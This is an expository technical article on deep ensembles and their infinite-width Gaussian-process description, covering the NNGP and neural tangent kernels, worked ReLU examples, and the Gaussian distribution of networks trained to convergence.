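# Deep Ensembles as Gaussian Processes: What Infinite-Width Theory Says About Ensemble Uncertainty

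## What are a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs are close to the known targets in a set of examples. Two training runs that start from different weights produce different networks. Both fit the examples, but their outputs can differ widely on an input unlike those examples. A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same architecture, trained independently on the same data from different random initial weights. Their combined output is the prediction, and the spread of their individual outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty.

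A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It extends the normal distribution from numbers to whole curves. Gaussian processes come from statistics and are older than deep ensembles, and theoretical work on very wide neural networks connects the two.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a cheap alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and are harder to train. In their recipe each network predicts a distribution for the target, not a single number. For regression, where the target is a real number y, the network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

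log σ²(x) / 2 + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

over the training examples. A larger σ² shrinks the second term and raises the first, so the loss is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error at that input. This loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The usual cross-entropy loss for classification already has that property, so classifiers need no change.

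A deep ensemble trains M networks in the same way, each with its own random initial weights and on the full training set in its own random order. The three researchers recommend M = 5 by default. They also tried bagging, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, which gives each member a random resample of the data. Performance got worse, and they point out that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Adversarial training, an optional extra, adds copies of the examples shifted slightly in a direction likely to raise the loss. It helped on some data sets, but they did not consider it strictly necessary.

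To combine the members, the recipe treats them as an equally weighted mixture. For regression the ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means, μ*(x) = (1/M) Σ μₘ(x), and its variance works out as

σ*²(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ*(x))²

The first sum is the average noise variance that the members predict. The second is the ensemble variance, which measures how much their means disagree. Suppose five networks predict means of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 at some input, each with a noise variance of 0.5. The ensemble mean is 3, the ensemble variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4, and the total variance is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

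For classification, the ensemble averages the members' class probabilities. This average may not show how much the members disagree. If four networks each give an image a 50% chance of showing a cat, the average is 50%, the same as if two gave 100% and two gave 0%. A common measure of this disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) uses it for climate forecasts. It is 0 for the first group of networks and 0.5 for the second, the largest value possible with two classes.

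### Why disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, which more examples of the same kind do not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. McAfee and Barnes give the example of forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Every known model has difficulty predicting it through the northern spring, so a network that forecasts a wide range of outcomes there may be correct, and the width is not evidence that it has learned badly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the modeller's choice of model class and input features.

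Disagreement among ensemble members can be read as epistemic uncertainty because all members fit the same data. Their predictions have to agree where the data determine the answer, but vary with the initial weights where the data leave it open. New examples in that region would bring the predictions together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave this as an intuition, describing ensembles as averaging over several models consistent with the training data, and supported it with experiments rather than a derivation.

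In one experiment, networks trained on images of handwritten digits were shown images of letters. The ensemble's average prediction on the letters grew less confident as more networks were added, which is the desired behaviour, since none of the ten digit classes was correct. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

McAfee and Barnes tested this interpretation more directly, using simulated climate data and 100 networks per ensemble. They trained three ensembles, on the years 1850 to 1949, 1850 to 2024 and 1850 to 2098. On held-out simulations of the earliest period, the networks disagreed less as the training data grew. As the simulated climate warmed, their disagreement increased along with forecast error, while their own noise estimates became less reliable.

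All this is evidence that disagreement rises and falls in the right places, but it is much weaker evidence that the disagreement is the right size. Members share an architecture, a loss and a data set, so an error that comes from any of these can appear in all of them at once, and the ensemble will then be confident and wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that what ensembles and their refinements capture is still essentially the randomness of training initialisation. The argument above doesn't explain why random initial weights, which engineers choose to keep training stable, should produce a spread that matches anyone's actual uncertainty. To explain that, we need a description of the spread itself, which the Gaussian process provides.

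### How ensembles are used and rated now

Scientists routinely use deep ensembles. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe a Google DeepMind weather model that represents aleatoric uncertainty by giving each network a fresh random noise vector at every forecast step. To represent epistemic uncertainty, they trained four networks from independent initial weights, and each network produces 14 of the 56 possible weather trajectories in a forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks that predict the results of car-crash simulations and reports a band of two standard deviations on either side of their mean.

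Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. Their main criticism is that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members, M, which explains why five members is common. They also note that the advantage over other methods narrows once each member is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

The benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, gave more mixed results. The ranking of methods varied by task, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best. Ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognising photographs from outside the training distribution. A single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer the cases it is least sure of.

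The result most relevant to the epistemic reading comes from active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Total uncertainty worked at least as well there as epistemic uncertainty, which should be the ideal guide. On a standard image data set, the ensembles did better mostly because they were better predictors to begin with. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be current estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the concept itself.

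### From weights to functions

Differences between ensemble members' weights are a poor guide to differences between their predictions. Two members can have very different weights and still make the same prediction for every input. For example, the network f(x) = a · max(0, b·x), which has one hidden unit, computes 6 · max(0, x) both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 6 and b = 1. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings of their weights, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the output unchanged.

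The solution is to work in function space, which means treating a network as the function it computes instead of as a list of weights. A network with random weights is then a random function. *Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a straight line f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, where w₀ and w₁ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each draw of the two weights gives one line, so the distribution over weights defines a distribution over lines.

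We can describe that second distribution without mentioning the weights. At any input x, f(x) has mean 0, and the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is 1 + x·x'. So f(1) has variance 2, f(2) has variance 5, and their covariance is 3. A line that is high at 1 will probably be high at 2 too.

### Gaussian processes and conditioning

The random line is a Gaussian process. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a set of random variables in which every finite selection is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values of a function, one for each possible input. A mean function m(x) and a kernel k(x, x') completely determine the process. The mean function gives the average value at each input, and the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs.

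Most kernels used in practice express an assumption about which inputs should have similar function values. The squared exponential kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), gives a covariance of 1 for identical inputs, about 0.61 for inputs one unit apart and about 0.01 for inputs three units apart. Functions from this process are smooth curves whose values at distant inputs are nearly independent. To sample one, a computer evaluates the kernel for every pair in a list of inputs and draws a Gaussian vector with the resulting covariance matrix. The vector contains the function's values at those inputs. Adding inputs to the list shows the curve in more detail without changing the distribution of the values at the original inputs.

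In Bayesian inference, the prior is the probability distribution that represents belief before the data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule produces from the prior and the data. Rasmussen and Williams give a simple picture of this update for a Gaussian process prior in their chapter *Regression*. If we draw many functions from the prior and discard every one that misses the training points, the remaining functions are samples from the posterior.

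Nobody computes it that way, since almost every draw would miss. For Gaussians the same operation, conditioning, has an exact formula. Let X be the training inputs and Y their targets, and assume for now that the prior mean is zero and the targets contain no noise. At a new input x the posterior is Gaussian with

mean: k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ Y

variance: k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x)

The row k(x,X) lists the covariance between the function's value at x and its value at each training input, which measures how relevant that training point is to x. The matrix k(X,X) holds the covariances among the training points, and its inverse keeps the formula from counting the information shared by nearly identical inputs twice. The product k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ is a row of weights, and the posterior mean is the weighted sum of the targets.

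In the variance, k(x,x) is the uncertainty at x before any data, and the subtracted term is the part that the training points remove. The targets Y do not appear in the variance, so under a fixed kernel, posterior uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the values observed there.

With one training point the matrices become single numbers. Suppose the training input x₁ has target 6, and suppose the kernel gives every input a prior variance of 4. For a new input whose covariance with x₁ is 2, the posterior mean is 2 × ¼ × 6 = 3 and the posterior variance is 4 − 2 × ¼ × 2 = 3. Other covariances give the following:

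| Covariance of the new input with x₁ | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the training input itself) | 6 | 0 |
| 3.6 | 5.4 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At the training input the function must pass through 6, so its variance there is 0. As the covariance falls, the mean returns to the prior's 0 and the variance rises to the prior's 4. At half the maximum covariance, the variance is only a quarter below the prior's, because the subtracted term is proportional to the square of the covariance.

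The posterior is also a Gaussian process, so we can draw sample functions from it. These functions all pass through the training points and spread apart away from them, much as the members of a deep ensemble do.

### The claim

Under a particular scaling of the weights, a very wide network trained to convergence with squared error loss is a random draw from a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives the process's mean function and kernel, which depend only on the architecture, the initialisation scheme and the training data. Members of an ensemble differ only in their independent random initial weights, so they are independent draws from the same Gaussian process, and the variance across the M members estimates that process's variance.

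The networks in this claim are simpler than those in the 2016 recipe. Each outputs a single number with no noise variance, so the ensemble's only measure of uncertainty is how much its networks disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this simpler version on a toy problem with 20 training points and got worse uncertainty estimates than when they trained the networks to predict a variance as well.

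A Gaussian process can have any mean function and any valid kernel, but it is a Bayesian posterior only if conditioning some prior on the training data gives exactly that mean and kernel.

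## Why does a wide network with random weights behave like a draw from a Gaussian process?

The Gaussian process that describes trained networks is derived from a simpler one, which describes untrained networks with random weights. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random numbers, none of which dominates the total, has a nearly normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual numbers. A wide network's output is such a sum, with one term for each hidden unit.

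### One hidden layer

Take a network with n hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = (σ/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Unit j multiplies the input by its own weight vector wⱼ, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function φ, and passes the result to the output with weight vⱼ. All the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the designer chooses the constant σ. Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that such a network converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units n grows.

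At a single input, the n terms vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x) are independent and have the same distribution, because each unit's weights are drawn independently in the same way. Their mean is 0, because vⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that the distribution of f(x) approaches a normal distribution as n grows.

For inputs x₁, …, x_k, unit j contributes a list of k numbers. The numbers within a list depend on one another because they come from the same wⱼ and vⱼ, but lists from different units are independent. The central limit theorem also applies to sums of independent lists, so f(x₁), …, f(x_k) are jointly Gaussian in the limit. This holds for any finite set of inputs, as the definition of a Gaussian process requires.

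The factor 1/√n keeps the output's variance finite and nonzero as the network widens. The variance of a sum of n independent terms with equal variance is n times the variance of one term, so without the factor the output's variance would grow in proportion to n. Dividing by n instead would shrink the output toward 0. Many implementations leave out the factor and draw each vⱼ with variance σ²/n. This gives the same distribution over functions at initialization, but the two versions behave differently during training.

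The kernel takes one more step. Since f has mean 0, the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is the average of their product. Multiplying out the two sums gives n² products. Those that pair two different units average to 0, because their output weights are independent with mean 0. The remaining n are all alike, and so

K(x,x') = σ² E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x')]

where E is the average over the random vector w. This is the NNGP kernel (for "neural network Gaussian process"). With one hidden layer the formula for the covariance is exact at every width. Only the Gaussian shape requires a wide network.

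The weights do not have to be normally distributed. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) proves the one-layer result for any independent weights with mean 0 and finite variance, as long as the output's variance is also finite. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) shows why finite variance matters with the example of output weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance isn't finite. With suitable scaling a limit still exists, but it isn't Gaussian, and a few hidden units keep large weights and visibly affect the function. In the Gaussian case, every output weight shrinks to zero and no single unit has a visible effect.

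### A running example

As a running example, take ReLU units, φ(u) = max(0, u), with no biases (constants added to a unit's input), and inputs of length 1. For a pair of such inputs x and x', only the cosine r of the angle between them matters. It is 1 for identical inputs, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Then w·x and w·x' are both normal with variance 1 and have correlation r.

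For identical inputs, the average of max(0, u)² over a standard normal u is ½, because the negative half contributes nothing. Setting σ² = 2 therefore gives K = 1 at r = 1. For other values of r the average has a known closed form, and the kernel is

K(r) = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π

At r = 0.5, where the inputs are 60° apart, this is (0.866 + 0.5 × 2.094)/π = 0.609. Perpendicular inputs have K = 1/π = 0.318 rather than 0, because about a quarter of the hidden units are active for both. Opposite inputs have K = 0, because any unit that is active for one is inactive for the other.

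### Where the width comes in

There is a second way to see the result, which shows what goes wrong in a narrow network. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, use it for their alternative derivation. Suppose we hold the hidden layer's weights fixed and leave only the output weights random. The output is then a sum of normal variables with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. In the running example its kernel is

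K̂(x,x') = (2/n) Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) max(0, wⱼ·x')

K̂ depends on the random hidden layer, so a random network of finite width is a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel is itself random. Its output distribution is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not Gaussian. As the width n grows, K̂ approaches K by the law of large numbers, because K̂ is an average over n independent units.

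At a single input, K̂ has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/n), which is 0.22 for 100 units and 0.02 for 10,000. At these widths, the output's distribution is still close to normal. Its fourth moment, which is sensitive to heavy tails, exceeds the normal value by a fraction 5/n, or 5% for 100 units.

### Deeper networks

In a network with two hidden layers, the input to each second-layer unit is itself a sum over the first layer's units, so in the limit it is a draw from the Gaussian process just described. The second layer applies φ to these draws and the output adds them up again. Repeating the argument gives a recursion, which Lee and colleagues write out for any number of layers. If the weights into each layer have variance σ_w² divided by the number of units feeding it, and the biases have variance σ_b², then

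K⁰(x,x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x')/d

Kˡ(x,x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z')]

Here d is the input dimension, and z and z' are normal variables with mean 0 whose variances and covariance come from the previous kernel Kˡ⁻¹. Each step needs only three numbers, Kˡ⁻¹(x,x), Kˡ⁻¹(x,x') and Kˡ⁻¹(x',x'), so we can compute the kernel of a 50-layer network without building the network.

This argument has a gap. The central limit theorem needs independent terms, but at finite width the second-layer units are dependent because they all take input from the same first layer. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, but in real networks no layer is infinitely wider than the next. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves the result when all layers widen together, even at very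 different rates. The proof uses a version of the central limit theorem for variables that may be dependent but whose joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. It requires a continuous activation function that grows no faster than a straight line, such as ReLU or sigmoid but not an exponential.

In the running example, if every later layer also has σ_w² = 2 and no biases, each extra layer applies K once more. Starting from r = 0.5, one layer gives K(0.5) = 0.609 and two give K(0.609) = 0.684.

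| Cosine r | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.738 | 0.898 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.872 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.855 |

This kernel becomes flatter with depth. After ten layers, even the outputs at opposite inputs have a correlation of 0.855, so a random network of that depth is nearly constant on the unit sphere. Lee and colleagues point out that the kernel carries information about the data only through its difference from the flat limit, and that in very deep networks this difference eventually falls below numerical precision.

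In a ReLU network without biases, the weight variance σ_w² changes the kernel's scale but not the correlations, since each layer multiplies the output variance by σ_w²/2. With σ_w² = 1 instead of 2, ten layers shrink the variance about a thousandfold. In a network whose activation is tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the weight variance also changes the kernel's shape. Depth makes all inputs look alike when biases dominate, but drives apart even similar inputs when weights dominate. Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian processes with these kernels classified images best near the boundary between the two regimes, where the kernel keeps its structure through the most layers.

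The activation function determines how smooth the random functions are. Neal's lecture contrasts smooth activations with step functions. With smooth activations, the correlation between outputs at nearby inputs falls with the square of the distance between the inputs, so the curves are smooth. With step functions, it falls in proportion to the distance, so the curves are as jagged as Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle. ReLU is in between, because its limiting functions have a slope everywhere, but the slope varies like a Brownian path.

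### An untrained ensemble is a sample from a prior

An ensemble of M wide, untrained networks is M independent draws from GP(0, K), the Gaussian process with mean 0 and kernel K. In the running example, each member's output at any input is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The members therefore disagree by the same amount everywhere, as they should before seeing any data. Architectures differ in the covariance between outputs at different inputs. With K(0.5) = 0.609, a member that outputs 1 at some input will output 0.609 on average at an input 60° away.

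We can read GP(0, K) as a Bayesian prior over functions, but hardly anyone chooses it as a prior. It follows from the choice of weight variances, which sets how much the members of an untrained ensemble disagree. In the running example, raising σ² from 2 to 8 doubles the standard deviation of the members' outputs at every input, even though we have no new reason to be less certain.

The Gaussian process may still be a reasonable prior. Lee and colleagues conditioned it on 45,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, treating the labels as numerical targets. Their best ReLU kernel classified 55.7% of test images correctly, compared with 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network they trained. Both figures are low for this data set because fully connected networks are poorly suited to images.

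In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that, on the same images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.072 for the conditioned Gaussian process and 0.209 for the corresponding trained network. They concluded that the network's overconfidence came partly from training rather than from the prior. Both experiments used Bayes' rule for conditioning, which is a different operation from training a network by gradient descent.

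### Finitely many inputs or whole functions

The central limit theorem argument applies to a finite list of inputs. Matthews and colleagues extend it to a countable list, which can be infinite as long as its items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This covers any test set, and so any table of ensemble predictions. It doesn't cover properties that depend on every point in a region, such as whether the function is continuous or whether it exceeds some threshold between the test points.

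Later work proved convergence for whole functions. In *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks*, Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021) proved that deep networks with normal weights converge as random continuous functions, with limits that are also continuous. In *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, Hanin (2021) replaced the assumption of normal weights with conditions on the moments of the weight distribution. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image.

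### How fast the convergence is

The convergence proofs don't give the width needed for a good approximation. More recent work bounds the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of random networks and the Gaussian process. This distance is the typical gap between a network and a Gaussian process draw when the two are paired as closely as their distributions allow. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) shows that for a broad class of architectures the distance is at most a constant times 1/√width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The result requires activation functions with bounded slope, such as ReLU.

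For a fixed set of inputs, the bound can improve to 1/width when the inputs' kernel matrix is invertible, but the constant depends on the set. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives a case where the bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs and becomes uninformative once there are as many inputs as hidden units. Measuring the error per input removes this growth. Wiederhold and colleagues use this measure to prove a 1/√width rate for whole functions on any bounded, closed region, though only for one hidden layer and polynomial activations.

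For ReLU, the proved convergence rates for whole functions are much slower. One earlier bound in that comparison, for a single hidden layer and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, shrinks roughly as width to the power −1/(8d − 2). In ten dimensions the exponent is about −1/78, so halving the bound would take about 2⁷⁸ times as many units. This slow rate probably reflects the method of proof more than the behavior of the networks.

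Experiments are more encouraging. Matthews and colleagues passed ten inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process. The discrepancy shrank as width increased, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. They also computed Bayesian posteriors for networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units each, and these agreed closely with the Gaussian process on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, on yacht hull drag, the finite network predicted better than the Gaussian process. Sampling was so slow that none of the data sets had more than 100 training points. For one data set it took 44 hours, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

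### Which architectures are covered

Adlam and colleagues list Gaussian-process limits for convolutional and recurrent networks, networks on graphs, and networks with skip connections, dropout or batch normalisation. Most of these limits follow from one framework, tensor programs, which represents a network as a sequence of random matrix multiplications and functions applied to each unit separately. Any network that can be written this way has a Gaussian limit under mild conditions, even if it reuses weights.

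The Gaussian limit does not carry over so easily to attention, the central operation in transformers. An attention head replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all of them. The averaging weights depend on similarity scores, which are scaled dot products of random projections of the vectors. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) shows that with the standard 1/√n scaling, these scores stay random however large the width n becomes. The output is Gaussian once we fix the scores, much as a narrow network's output is Gaussian once we fix its hidden layer. Widening the network removes the randomness in the hidden layer's effect but not in the attention scores, so the limit for attention is a mixture of Gaussians.

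There are two known ways to recover a Gaussian process. One is to scale the scores by 1/n, but this sends them all to zero, so the layer no longer measures similarity. The other, used in *Infinite attention* (2020), is to let the number of heads go to infinity as well, so that their random scores average out. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) also requires infinitely many heads. Sakai and colleagues say that practical transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, and their simulations match the non-Gaussian limit. For an untrained ensemble of such layers, the kernel still gives the variance and covariance of the members' outputs, but it no longer determines how often one member's output is far from the others.

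## What distribution do wide networks follow after training?

Training turns a network's random initial function, f₀, into a function that fits the data. For a very wide network, an exact formula gives the trained function as f₀ plus a correction that depends linearly on f₀'s errors at the training inputs. Because f₀ has a Gaussian distribution, the trained function does too.

### How a weight update changes a prediction

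Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, and take the squared-error loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers this loss by moving the weights in many small steps, each in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously in time:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output at xᵢ changes with that weight. When the weights move, the output at every other input x moves too. By the chain rule its rate of change is ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, and so

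df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The weights now enter only through inner products of gradients. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this inner product its name. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is Θ(x,x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x'), and with it the equation becomes

df(x)/dt = −Θ(x,X)(f(X) − Y)

During training, each example xᵢ changes the prediction at x in proportion to its remaining error times Θ(x,xᵢ). The kernel value Θ(x,xᵢ) is large when the same small change in the weights raises the outputs at both x and xᵢ.

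The equation holds for networks of any width. It is hard to solve because Θ depends on the current weights, so Θ is random at initialization and changes during training. Both the randomness and the change disappear as the width grows.

### Why every wide network has the same kernel

In the running example, f(x) = √(2/n) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to vⱼ is √(2/n) max(0, wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to wⱼ is √(2/n) vⱼ x if unit j is active and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying the gradients at x and x' gives

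Θ̂(x,x') = K̂(x,x') + (x·x') (2/n) Σⱼ vⱼ²

where the sum runs only over units that are active for both inputs. The hat marks the kernel of one particular network. The first term comes from training the output weights and is the random kernel K̂ of the previous section. The second comes from training the hidden weights.

As n grows, the first term tends to K, as before, and the second settles down in the same way. The average of vⱼ² is 1 and the chance that a unit is active for both inputs is (π − arccos r)/2π, where r is again the cosine of the angle between them. In the limit,

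Θ(r) = K(r) + r(π − arccos r)/π

This gives Θ(1) = 1 + 1 = 2 and Θ(0.5) = 0.609 + 0.333 = 0.942. At a single input, Θ̂ has mean 2 and standard deviation √(12/n), which is 0.35 for n = 100 hidden units and 0.035 for n = 10,000.

Jacot and colleagues proved the same convergence for fully connected networks of any depth and gave a recursion for the limit. In the notation used for K, it is

Θˡ(x,x') = Kˡ(x,x') + Θˡ⁻¹(x,x') σ_w² E[φ'(z) φ'(z')]

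starting from Θ⁰ = K⁰. Here φ' is the slope of the activation function, and z and z' are the same normal variables as in the recursion for Kˡ. The term Kˡ is again the contribution of the last layer of weights, and the rest comes from all the layers before it. In the running example each extra hidden layer adds 1 to Θ(1).

The infinite-width limit of the tangent kernel depends only on the architecture and the weight variances, so all members of a wide ensemble share one tangent kernel even though their initial weights differ.

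### Why the kernel stays fixed during training

Every gradient in the running example has a factor of 1/√n, so training changes each weight by an amount of order 1/√n. The output still changes by a finite amount, because it sums changes of order 1/n from each of the n units. The kernel Θ̂ is an average over units, and a typical unit's term changes by only about 1/√n, so the average barely changes.

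Each weight in a wide network moves very little during training, but the total distance the weights travel does not shrink with width. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) objects to the statement, often made, that the weights hardly move, because its truth depends on how one measures the movement. To change the output at a training input from f₀(x) to y, the weights must travel at least |f₀(x) − y| divided by the largest gradient norm along the way. In the running example the gradient norm is √Θ(1) = √2, so a network that starts at −0.5 and has to reach 1 must travel about 1.5/√2 = 1.06, however wide it is. With 10,000 hidden units and ten-dimensional inputs, that distance is spread over 110,000 weights, so a typical weight changes by about 0.003.

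The curvature shrinks as the network gets wider. Liu and colleagues study it through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In their simplest case, a network of width n with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, each trainable weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal. Its entries are of order 1/√n, and the curvature in any direction is at most the largest entry. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of n terms of order 1/n, so it stays the same size as n grows. Over any fixed distance in weight space, the output of a wider network is therefore closer to a linear function of the weights.

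The kernel is exactly constant if and only if the output is linear in the weights. Such a model can still be highly nonlinear in its input.

Width alone does not guarantee any of this. If a wide network's output h passes through a final nonlinear function g, the second derivatives of g(h) include g''(h) times products of the gradients of h, which do not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues found that the kernel of such a network changes during training even when every individual weight moves very little. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has the same effect. Gradient descent can still train these networks well, so good optimisation doesn't require a constant kernel.

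### The linearised network

For a wide network with a linear output, we can replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradients in this linearised network stay at their initial values, so its kernel is constant. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that a wide network and its linearised version learn nearly the same function. With high probability over the initial weights, the largest gap between their outputs during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows. The change in the real network's kernel has the same bound.

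The proof first shows that the kernel is stable during training, then bounds the gap that a slightly different kernel can cause between the real network and its linearised version. The two start from the same function and follow nearly the same equation. Both change in response to their errors on the training set, which decay exponentially, so the gap has little time to grow.

### Solving the equation

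With Θ constant, the equation for df(x)/dt is a linear differential equation. We solve it first at the training inputs. The errors there, f(X) − Y, change at the rate −Θ(X,X) times themselves, and hence

f_t(X) − Y = e^(−Θ(X,X)t) (f₀(X) − Y)

The exponential of a matrix acts separately along each eigenvector. The error component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so training removes the components with large eigenvalues first.

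Putting these errors back into the equation for a new input x and integrating over time gives

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) (I − e^(−Θ(X,X)t)) (Y − f₀(X))

with Q(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹. If Θ(X,X) has only positive eigenvalues, the exponential vanishes as t grows, and the fully trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) (Y − f₀(X))

The trained function is the initial function plus a correction. At the training inputs, the correction cancels the initial error. At any other input, the correction combines the initial training errors using the row of weights Q(x).

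*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints this formula with the wrong sign in equation 6 and again in the appendix's statement of the theorem. It puts a minus sign in front of the correction, which would make the network's output at a training input 2f₀ − y instead of y. The derivation in the same appendix has the right sign.

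If training the linearised network reaches zero error, it ends at the smallest weight change that fits all the targets, and this holds for more training methods than gradient flow. Every gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the gradients at the training inputs, and only one total change of this form fits all the targets. The size and order of the batches therefore affect the path but not the end point. The same is true of momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one.

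In the original deep-ensemble recipe, each member is trained on the data in its own random order. For members trained with squared error in the infinite-width limit, this order does not add to the spread of their predictions. The argument for this does not extend to optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

### The distribution of trained networks

Rearranging the formula separates what ensemble members share from what they don't:

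f(x) = Q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x) f₀(X)]

The first term is the same for every member. The bracket depends on the random initial function, whose values at x and X are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance K. A linear combination of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, and hence so is f(x), with

mean: Q(x) Y

variance: K(x,x) + Q(x) K(X,X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) K(X,x)

The variance is the ordinary rule for a difference, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A,B), with A = f₀(x) and B = Q(x) f₀(X). The same argument for two inputs gives the covariance

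K(x,x') + Q(x) K(X,X) Q(x')ᵀ − Q(x) K(X,x') − K(x,X) Q(x')ᵀ

These are the mean function and kernel of the Gaussian process that trained networks follow. To describe networks at an earlier time t, we replace Q(x) by Q(x)(I − e^(−Θ(X,X)t)) throughout. The distribution is Gaussian at every moment of training.

K describes the functions that the networks compute before training, and Θ describes how training spreads a correction from the training inputs to other inputs. Because the kernels differ, the variance is generally not that of a Bayesian posterior.

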